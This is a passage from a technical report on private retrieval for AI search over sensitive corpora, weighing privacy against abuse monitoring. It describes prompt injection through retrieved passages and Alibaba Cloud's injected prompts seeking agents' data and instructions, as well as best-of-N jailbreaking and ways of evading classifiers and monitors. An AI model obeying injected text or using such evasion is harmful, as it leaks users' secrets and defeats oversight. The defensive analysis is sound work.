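Running the model on the user's device is the most private option. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also consider AI features less concerning when the device does all the computing. But the device limits the size of the model. A modest model may be enough for RAG, because the passages supply the facts. The 7-billion-parameter model that Nguyen and colleagues used to test answer quality can run on a good laptop.

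If a separate company hosts the model, PIR only changes which company learns the secret. That can still help a battery company searching a patent library, because the library's customers may include its competitors, while a general model host has less reason to care about batteries. The patient gains less, because a health secret is sensitive whoever holds it, and the host may read prompts to look for abuse. The host can read the question on its own, whereas the servers in two-server PIR would have to collude to learn it.

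The host may also be a chain of companies. Aggregators such as OpenRouter pass prompts to inference providers, which run the models. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a test by Dragos, a security company. Its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty cloud account. If anyone used the login details, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

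At least three providers showed signs of a leak. Some of the stolen prompts came from requests made with zero data retention (ZDR), where a provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. A user who avoids the corpus owner's model may therefore end up trusting a less secure company.

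If one company runs both the corpus and the model, PIR adds overhead and protects almost nothing unless something also hides the prompt. Some hosts promise that even they can't read prompts. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of Confer, a chatbot run by Moxie Marlinspike of the messaging app Signal. The main ways to keep such a promise are homomorphic encryption and TEEs.

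### Running the model on encrypted text

With homomorphic encryption, the model host never decrypts the prompt or the answer. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google tool that converts ordinary programs to work on encrypted data, but the tool's published examples so far are small models.

On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs a whole language model this way. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that it runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors at about two tokens a second, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. The server runs all 32 layers on the encrypted prompt and chooses each token without decrypting it. A ciphertext becomes unreadable after too many multiplications, so the server must keep refreshing it, a slow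 step called bootstrapping. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that Bel-0 chose a different token from the ordinary model in only 0.028% of about 304,000 cases.

Bel-0 can't yet do RAG because its prompt is limited to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 513, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. An average passage in the medical library has about 170 words, or more than 200 tokens, so not even one would fit. Longer prompts would require more computation per token. Designers could avoid some of that computation by leaving public parts of the prompt, such as standard instructions, unencrypted. The retrieved passages would have to stay encrypted, because the choice of passages reveals the question.

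A 100-token answer takes about a minute. Belfort estimates it could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar if several users shared one processor. At that rate, the answer would cost 3.6 cents, about 30 times the estimated cost of retrieving the passages privately. Faisal puts the figure for the same model without encryption at 5.6 million tokens per dollar. That makes Bel-0 2,000 times as expensive, although the same article puts the difference at "more than 600 times".

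The server also needs about 45 gigabytes of keys for every secret key in use. To avoid storing a set for each user, Belfort has everyone share one secret key in this preview, which makes the preview suitable only for test data. Later versions will use individual keys. Belfort aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029. Bel-0 relies on lattice-based encryption, as the compact PIR schemes do, so a strong enough attack on ring LWE would expose prompts as well as PIR queries.

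### Running the model in protected hardware

A TEE is much faster because the model works on unencrypted text inside a machine that the operator can't look into. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and blocks the operator's own software from reading it. This is called isolation. The client also needs to know what is running inside, and attestation provides that. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a process that works roughly like this:

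1. The provider publishes its source code, along with a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it loads. This is called the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a certificate that contains the measurement.
4. The client checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published fingerprint and encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it.
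5. Software inside the machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

If the published code doesn't store prompts, the certificate gives the client evidence that the provider is keeping a ZDR promise.

The largest AI companies are working on private inference. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on it. Google announced a similar service for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Smaller companies such as Phala and NEAR AI already offer TEE-based inference as their main selling point.

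### When the hardware fails

In September 2026, researchers from three universities and Google published DDRop, an attack on Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the attacker inserts a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The board, which costs less than $200 to build, silently drops some of the processor's writes to memory. The processor later reads old encrypted data and treats it as current, because the hardware doesn't check that the data is up to date.

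The researchers used DDRop to read a protected machine's memory on Intel's TDX. They also overwrote the measurement, which would let an attacker's machine pass as a trusted one.

The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to the machine. Few outsiders could manage that, but the operator could, and the TEE is meant to keep the operator out. The patient is therefore safer if the library rents its TEE from a cloud company, because the library's staff can't open the machine, and the cloud company, which can, has less interest in questions about HIV.

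### When the software or settings fail

The 2026 attacks on Phala and NEAR AI didn't require a circuit board. OpenRouter apparently dropped Phala after the Dragos report. According to Miller, the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a separate, earlier problem in June, when a flaw in Phala's cloud service let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to customers' protected machines.

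At NEAR AI, the flaw was in the software inside the TEE. The company served its models with SGLang, an open-source program with an administrative function that could run code sent to it. NEAR AI had not set a password for that function, and a bug in its own proxy let an outsider reach it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on one server, including confidential ones. The hardware had correctly certified which code was running, but the code was unsafe. Volunteer reviewers had spotted the missing password in August, but not the proxy bug.

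Certificates can also be incomplete. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues the firm found before Meta launched the feature, eight of them severe. In one, the machine loaded a settings file after taking its measurement, so a malicious insider could have used the file to run spying software while the certificate still looked valid. In another, an attacker who broke into one machine could have reused its certificate indefinitely, because nothing tied it to a particular connection. Meta fixed both.

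Attackers can exploit flaws like these remotely, so users are at risk even when the operator is honest. A client can check a certificate automatically, but somebody has to read the code behind it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the open-source software that Phala and NEAR AI both build on.

### Searching inside a TEE instead of using PIR

If the library trusts a TEE to run the model, it could run the search engine there too. Each search could then use an ordinary index and take about 10 milliseconds of one core's time, compared with the 19 core-seconds estimated for a private query. This setup would also suit a publisher that sells documents one at a time, because the software could release only the documents each customer has paid for.

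In exchange, users would have to trust the chip's maker, the software and whoever has access to the machine, instead of a mathematical assumption. A future attack on LWE could expose old queries, but a future hardware flaw would not if the machine had erased them and their keys. Anyone who had recorded the encrypted traffic to the machine could still try to break its encryption.

A TEE can also leak the access pattern. It encrypts the contents of memory, but the operator's software can often observe which 4-kilobyte blocks the protected program accesses. Each passage in the earlier examples is also 4 kilobytes, so an operator that knows where each one is stored can tell which one the patient retrieved.

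Oblivious RAM (ORAM), which Meta uses in its link check, prevents this by moving the data around. One common version stores the records in a binary tree and assigns each one to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a record, the program reads every record on its path, assigns the one it wants to a new random path, then re-encrypts everything it read and writes it back. The operator sees one random path per read, even if the program reads the same record twice.

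With 8.8 million passages and four records at each node of the tree, a path contains about 90 records. A search that compares the question with a thousand embeddings would read about 90,000 records, or 1% of the index. The program could instead read all 6.8 gigabytes of embeddings in order, which takes about 0.7 seconds and looks the same for every question. It would then need ORAM only to fetch the text. Either way, the number of reads has to be fixed in advance.

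### Timing and the number of searches

None of these methods hides that a user is searching. A relay can hide the user's network address, and an agent can make the same number of searches for every question, but neither hides when the user asks.

To hide that, the client would have to search day and night, sending dummy searches when there is no question. If it sent one search every 15 minutes, it would use about 11 cents and 4.5 gigabytes of traffic a day, by the estimates for the medical library, and the patient may have to wait up to 15 minutes for a reply. This would be easier for a hospital than for someone with a phone.

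If the client always sends a prompt two seconds after a search, the library and the model host could also compare the times in their logs to match prompts to library accounts. This matters most if the patient uses the model anonymously. A random delay would make the match harder but would slow down the answer.

### Links and tools that give the question away

Passages often contain links. If the client opens one to load an image or check a source, the website's operator can see which page the user wanted. A corpus owner could put a different link to its own website in every passage, and any visit would then show which passage the client had retrieved. The web addresses in the Dragos prompts worked much the same way.

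Even if the client opens no links, the model host might. In response to OpenRouter's report, the Chinese AI company MiniMax disclosed that its security system had extracted links from some prompts, including prompts from ZDR requests, and automatically opened some of those links, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese version of the anoni.net article. Such a visit would come from the host's address instead of the patient's, but the corpus owner could check which account had searched just before it.

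The client can prevent this by removing links before it displays the passages or sends them to a model. If users need the images or linked documents, the corpus owner can add them to the corpus so that clients can fetch them with PIR too.

An agent can leak the question more directly. After a private search of the library, it might send "dolutegravir St John's wort" to an ordinary web search engine, whose operator could read it. The client can block tools like this while the agent works on a private question, or ask the user before each call.

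Text from a server can also trick an agent into revealing information. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop. A corpus owner could hide an instruction in every passage that tells agents to add the user's question to their next web request. PIR would not prevent this, because the agent itself would send the question. The safest defence is to give the model no outside connection except private search on a fixed schedule.

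### A server that cheats and watches for errors

PIR usually assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious one could mount a selective-failure attack by giving a single client a hint and answers computed from an altered copy of the corpus, in which only passage 4,012, the dolutegravir leaflet, is garbled. If the client then repeats its search or reports an error, the server learns that it wanted that leaflet; otherwise, it probably wanted something else.

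The client can hide some errors by finishing its usual schedule, but the patient may ask again. The client could also miss the change if the server replaced the leaflet with a plausible false version.

Authenticated PIR, which Simone Colombo and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects against both problems. The client either gets the genuine record or detects cheating, and an error reveals nothing about which record the client requested.

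With two servers, this adds little overhead. Each server computes a short code, called a hash, for every record, then combines the hashes in pairs until it has one final hash that depends on every record. The client checks that both servers report the same final hash. Each record comes with the hashes the client needs to recompute the final hash from it, which take up about 640 bytes for a corpus of a million passages.

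The client XORs the two servers' answers, so if one server alters its answer, the result changes and the check fails whichever record the client wanted. The server's operator already knows whether the answer was altered, so the error gives the operator no new information. This works as long as at least one server is honest. On a 3-gigabyte database of encryption keys, Colombo and colleagues' two-server scheme needed less than 1.2 core-seconds per query, about the same as ordinary PIR.

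With a single server, attaching hashes to each record isn't enough, because only a client that wanted the garbled leaflet would find an error. The client needs a short digest of the whole corpus from a source it trusts, such as a public log, and a protocol in which any change to the corpus makes the check fail, whichever record the client wants. The first schemes of this kind required 30 to 100 times the resources of ordinary single-server PIR. VeriSimplePIR, which Leo de Castro and Keewoo Lee published in 2024, does most of the checking during preparation, so checking adds little work to each query when the server is honest.

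Authentication proves that the patient's leaflet matches the published corpus, but not that it is medically correct. A corpus owner could still publish the same false leaflet to everyone, although other readers could then notice the error.

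## What abuse monitoring does with queries, and which signals PIR removes

How much abuse monitoring a corpus owner loses by adopting PIR depends on which signals the monitoring uses. Most public information about such monitoring comes from companies that run language models, because few corpus owners publish anything about theirs.

### From one request to a ban

Monitoring usually has five stages:

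1. Software checks each request as it arrives and may block it.
2. The provider stores the request, the response and the result of the check for a limited time.
3. Software looks for patterns across a user's requests, and across accounts.
4. Another model or a person reviews the cases that look most serious.
5. The provider warns or bans the user, and sometimes reports them to the authorities.

Microsoft describes most of these stages for the OpenAI models it hosts. Classifiers trained to recognise harmful text give each prompt and response a severity level. Another system tracks how often a customer triggers the classifiers, how severe the content is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's restrictions. A language model may then recheck the flagged text. If the result is uncertain, an authorised employee can review the text with a manager's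 approval. Except in severe or recurring cases, customers usually get a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends their access. Some customers are exempt from human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for them.

Investigations can also start with leads from partners and public sources, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists alongside the company's own detection tools.

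Some bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and granted about 1,700 of them, or 3%. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because many banned users never appeal and the company judges the appeals itself.

The largest published reporting figures have little to do with searching. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made about 14,800 child-safety reports, and 85% of them came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hiding text searches of a corpus would not affect those reports.

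### What providers store, and for how long

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

The default also covers retrieval. OpenAI can host a customer's documents in a vector store, a collection that a model can search by meaning. It keeps the documents until the customer deletes them and the abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and zero data retention (ZDR) isn't available for this service. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for embedding requests for 30 days by default, but ZDR is available for those. A single question could therefore leave readable copies in the embedding request, the search and the prompt.

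If the model searches another company's corpus through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, that company's retention rules apply to whatever it receives. PIR would make the most difference in this case, because the user may know nothing about those rules.

Anthropic used to offer zero data retention (ZDR) to business customers on all its models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a stricter rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. It already retained data from consumer accounts, so the rule changed retention only for organisations with ZDR. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now also applies to versions 5.1 and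 5.2.

Anthropic's stated reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. An espionage or extortion campaign can also consist of many small tasks. Anthropic adds that its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags them, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

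Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic as expecting the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI is instead keeping ZDR and adding a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic has since let some organisations use the Fable models with ZDR temporarily, while it builds a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account.

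OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should hold the text, but both consider it inadequate to check requests only one at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero data retention customers check requests this way, and that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument about attacks spread over several sessions and accounts.

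### Why a single flag means little

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, and ten of them are malicious. Its classifier detects 90% of the malicious queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it flags nine malicious queries and about 1,000 innocent ones.

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of all queries. At five minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take 84 hours. If the service instead banned everyone whose query was flagged, it would ban about 110 innocent people for every attacker. With a tenth as many false alarms, flagged innocent queries would still outnumber flagged malicious ones by 11 to 1.

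Combining each user's flags over time helps much more. Suppose the million queries come from 200,000 users who send five a day each, and the ten malicious queries come from ten users who send one a day each. Over 30 days, an ordinary user sends 150 queries and gets an average of 0.15 false flags, while an attacker gets about 27 true ones. A service that reviews only users with at least four flags in that period finds all ten attackers and, if false alarms are random, only about four ordinary users. Its reviewers look at about 14 accounts in a month instead of 30,000 flags.

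False alarms aren't random, because some people's legitimate work looks dangerous. Suppose 5% of false alarms come from 100 virologists, each of whom has one query in ten flagged. Each virologist would get about 15 flags a month, so nearly all of them would be on the list. The list would then contain about 113 accounts, ten of them malicious. That is still few enough to review, and a reviewer who can see a month of someone's queries has a better chance of telling vaccine research from an attempt to build a weapon.

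The service could do this counting without storing any text, since it only needs to record that an account has been flagged. It needs stored text to detect abuse when no single request is suspicious enough to flag. An OpenAI manager gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Stored text also lets investigators review an account's earlier requests after a new one raises suspicion.

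With PIR, the corpus owner's classifier would have no text to classify, so it would produce no flags to count or review.

### What providers report having caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several support the argument for looking across requests. A group in northern Yemen developing rocket guidance software divided its work among many sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. A buyer in Moscow, probably acting for the Russian government and defence industry, asked for help with price quotes and tender documents, each of which looked mundane.

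A network of fake dating apps was even harder to recognise from a single exchange. Its instructions to Claude, Anthropic's model, read like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing in any one conversation showed that the customers believed they were talking to real people. In two weeks of activity, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI characters that had talked to at least 25,000 people.

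One case began with a check on a single request rather than a long record. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic used information about the accounts behind the request to widen its investigation, and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its location and used a ZDR service to hide the content of its requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

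Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military or other harmful uses. A provider can run a search like this only if it has kept the text. The search also means examining the work of many scientists who have done nothing dangerous.

Some monitoring protects the customers themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, describes attackers who used a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together.

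Other evidence doesn't depend on reading anything. In February 2026, Anthropic described three campaigns to copy its models' abilities by collecting their answers in bulk. It traced the campaigns to particular companies partly through network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies. The volume and structure of the prompts also stood out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts that were active mainly during business hours in mainland China and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

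The evidence in these cases was what people typed into a chatbot or sent to a model, along with their account records. In one case, OpenAI calls the scammers' own inputs its primary evidence. None of the cases depended on a query to a document corpus.

The queries most like retrieval queries came from the group active during Chinese business hours, which asked ChatGPT for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings. Its members could have put similar questions to a searchable corpus. In another case, someone gathering intelligence on microwave weapons used more than a dozen public and commercial databases. The database owners may have received some revealing queries, but Anthropic detected the account from the use of its own model.

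There is therefore little evidence that reading retrieval queries catches serious misuse. Corpus owners may not look for misuse, may not publish what they find, or may have little to find. The model companies' reports are also imperfect evidence for the value of monitoring, because each company chooses its most notable cases and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. The closest Anthropic comes to saying how many attacks it would have missed without stored text is "several".

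### Signal by signal

The table compares ZDR with PIR for a corpus owner that requires users to log in. It assumes the PIR scheme isn't designed to reveal the topic of a query.

| Signal | With ZDR | With PIR | What the corpus owner still has under PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query text | Readable during processing | Removed | An encrypted or random-looking message |
| Documents returned | Readable during processing | Removed | The size of the reply |
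| Topic sequences | Weakened | Removed | Which corpus the user searched |
| Links between accounts | Weakened | Weakened | Shared addresses, payment details and timing |
| Bulk copying | Weakened | Weakened | The number of queries |
| Identity | Kept | Kept | The account |
| Payment | Kept | Kept | Who paid, and for how many queries |
| Volume and timing | Kept | Kept | When each query arrived |

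A corpus owner that can read queries might link two accounts because they ask unusual questions in the same words, or because one continues where the other stopped. PIR removes that evidence. The owner would still see shared infrastructure, which Anthropic used to link two groups of accounts that were part of an operation monitoring Chinese dissidents.

PIR hides bulk copying only partly, because copying takes many queries and the owner can still count them. In the earlier example of a million passages, each SimplePIR reply contains about 16 passages, so copying the corpus takes about 60,000 queries. If the owner allows 1,000 queries a month, one account would need about five years. But the owner can't tell an account working through the entire corpus from a hospital pharmacy rereading the same few hundred leaflets. In a streaming design such as Piano, every client receives the whole corpus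 at the start, so there is no copying to detect.

Identity and payment details remain available for abuse monitoring only if the service keeps asking users for them. Apple's relay and single-use tokens remove the link between a request and a particular user, but they are additions to PIR, and an owner can leave them out. Query volume and timing also become less informative if clients send dummy queries.

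The signals that remain are weak evidence of harm. If the owner of the service in the base-rate example switched to PIR and reviewed the busiest 1% of its users, it would be reviewing 2,000 people. Even if all ten attackers were among them, only one in 200 of the people reviewed would be an attacker, and most of the others might be pharmacists or librarians. The reviewers would have no queries to read, so they couldn't narrow the list any further.

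A pattern of use can still justify a limited response. An owner could slow down an account that suddenly sends fifty times as many queries as usual, or ask its user to log in again, without accusing anyone. That might also catch some stolen accounts, but it would miss a thief who searched at the account's normal rate, even if the searches were for subjects its real user had never looked up.

### How this differs from zero retention

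Under zero data retention (ZDR), the server reads the query and deletes it after answering, while under PIR it never has a readable query. Both can sound like a promise that the provider keeps no queries.

The difference matters most for the live check. Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including from customers with ZDR. A provider can therefore refuse a dangerous request and keep a record of the refusal. In the base-rate example, a corpus owner using PIR would get no flags, while a service with ZDR would still get its 1,009 flags a day and could count them by account. The service's reviewers would have trouble checking those flags, however, because the text would be gone.

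A provider can also make exceptions to ZDR. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse even for ZDR customers, and keeps suspected images for manual review. It reserves the right to end a customer's ZDR on a particular model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people review it.

A corpus owner using PIR has no similar option. It can suspend a suspicious account or require the user's future queries to be readable, but it can't recover earlier queries as long as the encryption holds. With two servers, the operators could recover them by combining their logs, but only if both had kept logs.

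OpenAI also makes its ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. A company that runs a chatbot for its employees can do this because it can still read what they type. If the employees' devices sent PIR queries directly to a medical library, the employer could monitor those queries only by adding software to the devices.

PIR stops the corpus owner from reading queries, which hinders monitoring but protects privacy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where the service stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. Users have to trust the answers, which can be wrong, as the OpenRouter leaks showed. With PIR, the answers matter much less, because the corpus owner holds only messages it can't read.

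PIR also protects people whose innocent queries would be flagged for review, about 1,000 queries a day in the base-rate example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. To tell which, a reviewer has to look at more of the person's activity, which for a patient could mean reading several weeks of questions about HIV.

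### What else the corpus owner loses

Most organisations read their search logs for reasons unrelated to abuse. A medical library might notice that hundreds of people have searched for a new drug and found nothing, and write a leaflet about it. It might also see that readers who type "water tablets" need the passages on diuretics, and adjust its search to return them. With PIR, the library sees neither the words nor the results. It could test its search on volunteers' queries or on public collections such as MS MARCO, but those may not resemble what its own users ask.

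The corpus owner would also lose the count of how often each document is used. Publishers may pay authors according to readership, and libraries use these counts to decide which subscriptions to renew. An owner can still charge for each query under PIR, but it can't charge more for some documents than for others unless the protocol also handles prices.

PIR also makes corrections harder. If the library discovers a dangerous dosing error in one leaflet, it can't find out which users retrieved that leaflet. It would have to warn everyone, or rely on the client software to record what it fetched and check those records against a public list of corrections.

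Faults are also harder to diagnose. When a user complains that a search returned nothing useful, support staff can't look up the query. The user would have to send them the query, which the user might have wanted to keep private.

### When the model host can still read everything

The strongest reason to think these losses matter little for safety is that another party usually monitors for abuse too. PIR doesn't hide the user's question from the model host, which can run its own checks.

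The host can also judge a query better than the library can. A poison-control nurse and a poisoner might send the same search about a toxin, but the host sees the rest of the conversation, including what the user wants to do with the passages. Investigators in the published cases worked from this kind of material. If the host keeps monitoring, hiding the search from a library may weaken abuse monitoring very little.

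This argument is weaker when people spread their work over several models. OpenAI reports that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation. The platform for life scientists that Anthropic investigated used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Each host then sees only part of the work. If all those models searched the same specialised corpus, its owner might be the only party to see the whole series of topics. The owner's view therefore doesn't always duplicate the host's, though no published case shows a corpus owner making use of this.

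Sometimes no host can read the question. The user may run a model on their own computer or read the documents without a model. Anthropic found that someone had used Claude to help build a mass-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in use. Encrypted inference and properly working TEEs also prevent the host from reading the prompt.

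In those cases, the corpus owner may be the only outsider able to read the query, and PIR prevents the owner from reading it. The loss to abuse monitoring may still be small for a public corpus, because someone who can download all the documents can search them locally without sending any queries, whether or not the owner offers PIR. The loss is greatest when the documents are available only through the owner's search service, because the user then has to send a query to get them and no one else has a record of it.

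## Safeguards that work without reading the query

A corpus owner that adopts PIR can't read queries, but it still chooses which documents to serve and which users to admit. It can also require each hidden query to pass some kind of check.

### Removing dangerous passages

The corpus owner can screen the documents instead of the queries. Before building the private index, it can run a classifier over the corpus, have people review the flagged passages, and remove the dangerous ones. This is ordinary content moderation, and it reveals nothing about any user.

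Reviewing passages also takes less work than reviewing queries. Suppose 880 of the medical library's 8.8 million passages are dangerous, and the classifier has the same error rates as in the base-rate example. It flags 792 dangerous passages and about 8,800 harmless ones. Reviewing all of these at five minutes each takes about 800 hours, as much as reviewing ten days of flagged queries. If 1% of the passages change each week, reviewers need another eight hours a week. A reviewer's mistake does less harm, because it withholds a useful passage instead of putting an innocent person under suspicion.

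In this example, the classifier misses 88 dangerous passages, and the owner will never know who retrieves them. Other passages are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, such as four papers that each describe one step of making a toxin. Many dangerous passages also protect people, so the owner can't remove them. Pharmacists, for example, need lists of fatal drug interactions to keep patients safe, though a poisoner could use the same lists.

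Curation matters for RAG because retrieval can restore knowledge that developers have kept out of a model. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered information about biological threats out of the data they used to train models. The models lacked that knowledge but could still use it when a prompt supplied it.

### A readable channel for restricted passages

The owner can move dangerous passages to a second service that doesn't use PIR, rather than delete them. Approved users log in to that service, and the owner reads and monitors their queries there as usual.

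The owner can see which service a person contacts, so using the second service is a signal. The base-rate example had 200,000 users, including ten attackers and 100 virologists. If only the attackers and virologists apply for access, one applicant in 11 is an attacker, compared with one user in 20,000 overall, and 110 applications are few enough for the owner to check carefully. But an attacker who knows this will probably look elsewhere, so the second service may deter attackers more often than it catches them.

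The two services need separate indexes. If the private index listed the restricted passages, a client might find one through a private search and request it from the readable service a few seconds later, revealing what the private search was about. The owner should therefore leave restricted passages out of the private index, and the client should never switch services without asking the user. The drawback is that people without access may not learn that a passage exists.

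Vetted access is common for sensitive medical data, but it can be hard to set up for disputed research. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, and that only people who needed the details receive them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded two months later that nobody could create such a system quickly enough, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

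### Identity checks and quotas

The owner can verify a user's name or employer before opening an account. The user loses anonymity, but the queries stay hidden. The check deters some attackers and gives investigators a name if evidence turns up elsewhere. It does little against stolen accounts or front companies. For example, the operator of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned regained access within days.

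Quotas limit bulk copying, but 60 accounts could copy in a month what takes one account five years, so quotas depend on identity checks that keep one person from opening many accounts. They also can't stop someone who needs only five passages.

Companies have used both controls for decades. With ordinary accounts, though, the owner can also see when and how often each person searches.

### Anonymous tokens

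Anonymous tokens let the owner enforce a quota without knowing who sent a particular query. Alex Davidson, one of FrodoPIR's designers, and colleagues introduced a widely used version, Privacy Pass, in 2018. It works as follows:

1. The client picks a random serial number and uses a public formula to turn it into another number, *T*.
2. The client picks a secret number *r*, logs in to its account and sends *T*ʳ, which disguises *T*.
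3. The owner checks that the account has some of its quota left. It raises the disguised number to the power of its secret key *k* and returns the result, with a proof that it used the same key as for everyone else.
4. The client removes the disguise, which leaves *T*ᵏ. The serial number and *T*ᵏ together form the token.
5. Later, the client sends the token with a query, without logging in and through a relay that hides its network address.
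6. The owner computes *T*ᵏ from the serial number and checks that it matches. It rejects any serial number it has seen before.

For example, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 23, *T* is 2, *r* is 3 and the owner's key is 7. The client sends 2³, or 8, and the owner returns 8⁷, which is 12. The client raises 12 to the power 4 and gets 13, the same as 2⁷. The power 4 undoes the power 3 because 3 × 4 = 12 and the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The owner saw 8 when it issued the token and 13 when the client spent it, and it can't match the two without *r*.

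The proof in step 3 stops the owner from using a different key for each person to recognise their tokens later. Timing can still identify a user if the client spends a token as soon as it collects it, so the client should collect a month's supply in advance. The owner then knows how many tokens each account received, but not when the user spent them.

Tokens weaken the abuse signals that remain under PIR. The owner can't tell which account is suddenly searching at night, and a user can sell or give away unused tokens. The owner can stop issuing tokens to a banned account, but it can cancel those already issued only by changing its key, which cancels everyone else's tokens too.

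The technology is mature. The Internet Engineering Task Force published standards for Privacy Pass in 2024, and Truecaller's private lookup already uses single-use tokens.

### A classifier on the user's device

The client has the question in readable form and can run a classifier on it before encryption. If the question looks dangerous, the client can show a warning, refuse to search or report the user. A client that only warns or refuses reveals nothing to the corpus owner.

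But the user controls the device, and PIR prevents the corpus owner from telling from the query whether the classifier ran. An attacker can disable the classifier or write a client without one. Phone makers offer ways to certify that an app is genuine, which makes this harder but also excludes people who use other software. An attacker can also test wordings against the classifier until one passes, without contacting the owner.

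On-device checks are already common where they benefit the user. Apple's Communication Safety blurs nude images on children's devices without notifying Apple. A medical library's app could run a similar check for questions about overdoses and show a crisis line before the results. That might help a person in distress, but it wouldn't stop someone determined to poison another person.

### Proving that a query passed a policy

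A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The user's software could use one to prove that an encrypted query contains a question that a particular classifier accepts. The server would answer only queries with a valid proof, so an attacker couldn't bypass the classifier simply by removing it from the software.

In 2022, Paul Grubbs and colleagues applied this idea to networks that block certain websites. A device looks up a website's address through an encrypted connection and proves to the network that the site isn't on the blocklist, without revealing which site it is.

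The same proof would be pointless for a list of banned records in a PIR corpus, because the owner could simply leave those records out. It could be useful only for a policy about the question itself, which requires a proof that the client ran a neural classifier. That works roughly as follows:

1. The owner publishes the classifier and the score above which it rejects a question.
2. The client runs the classifier on the question. It makes a commitment, a short string that fixes all the numbers in the calculation without revealing them.
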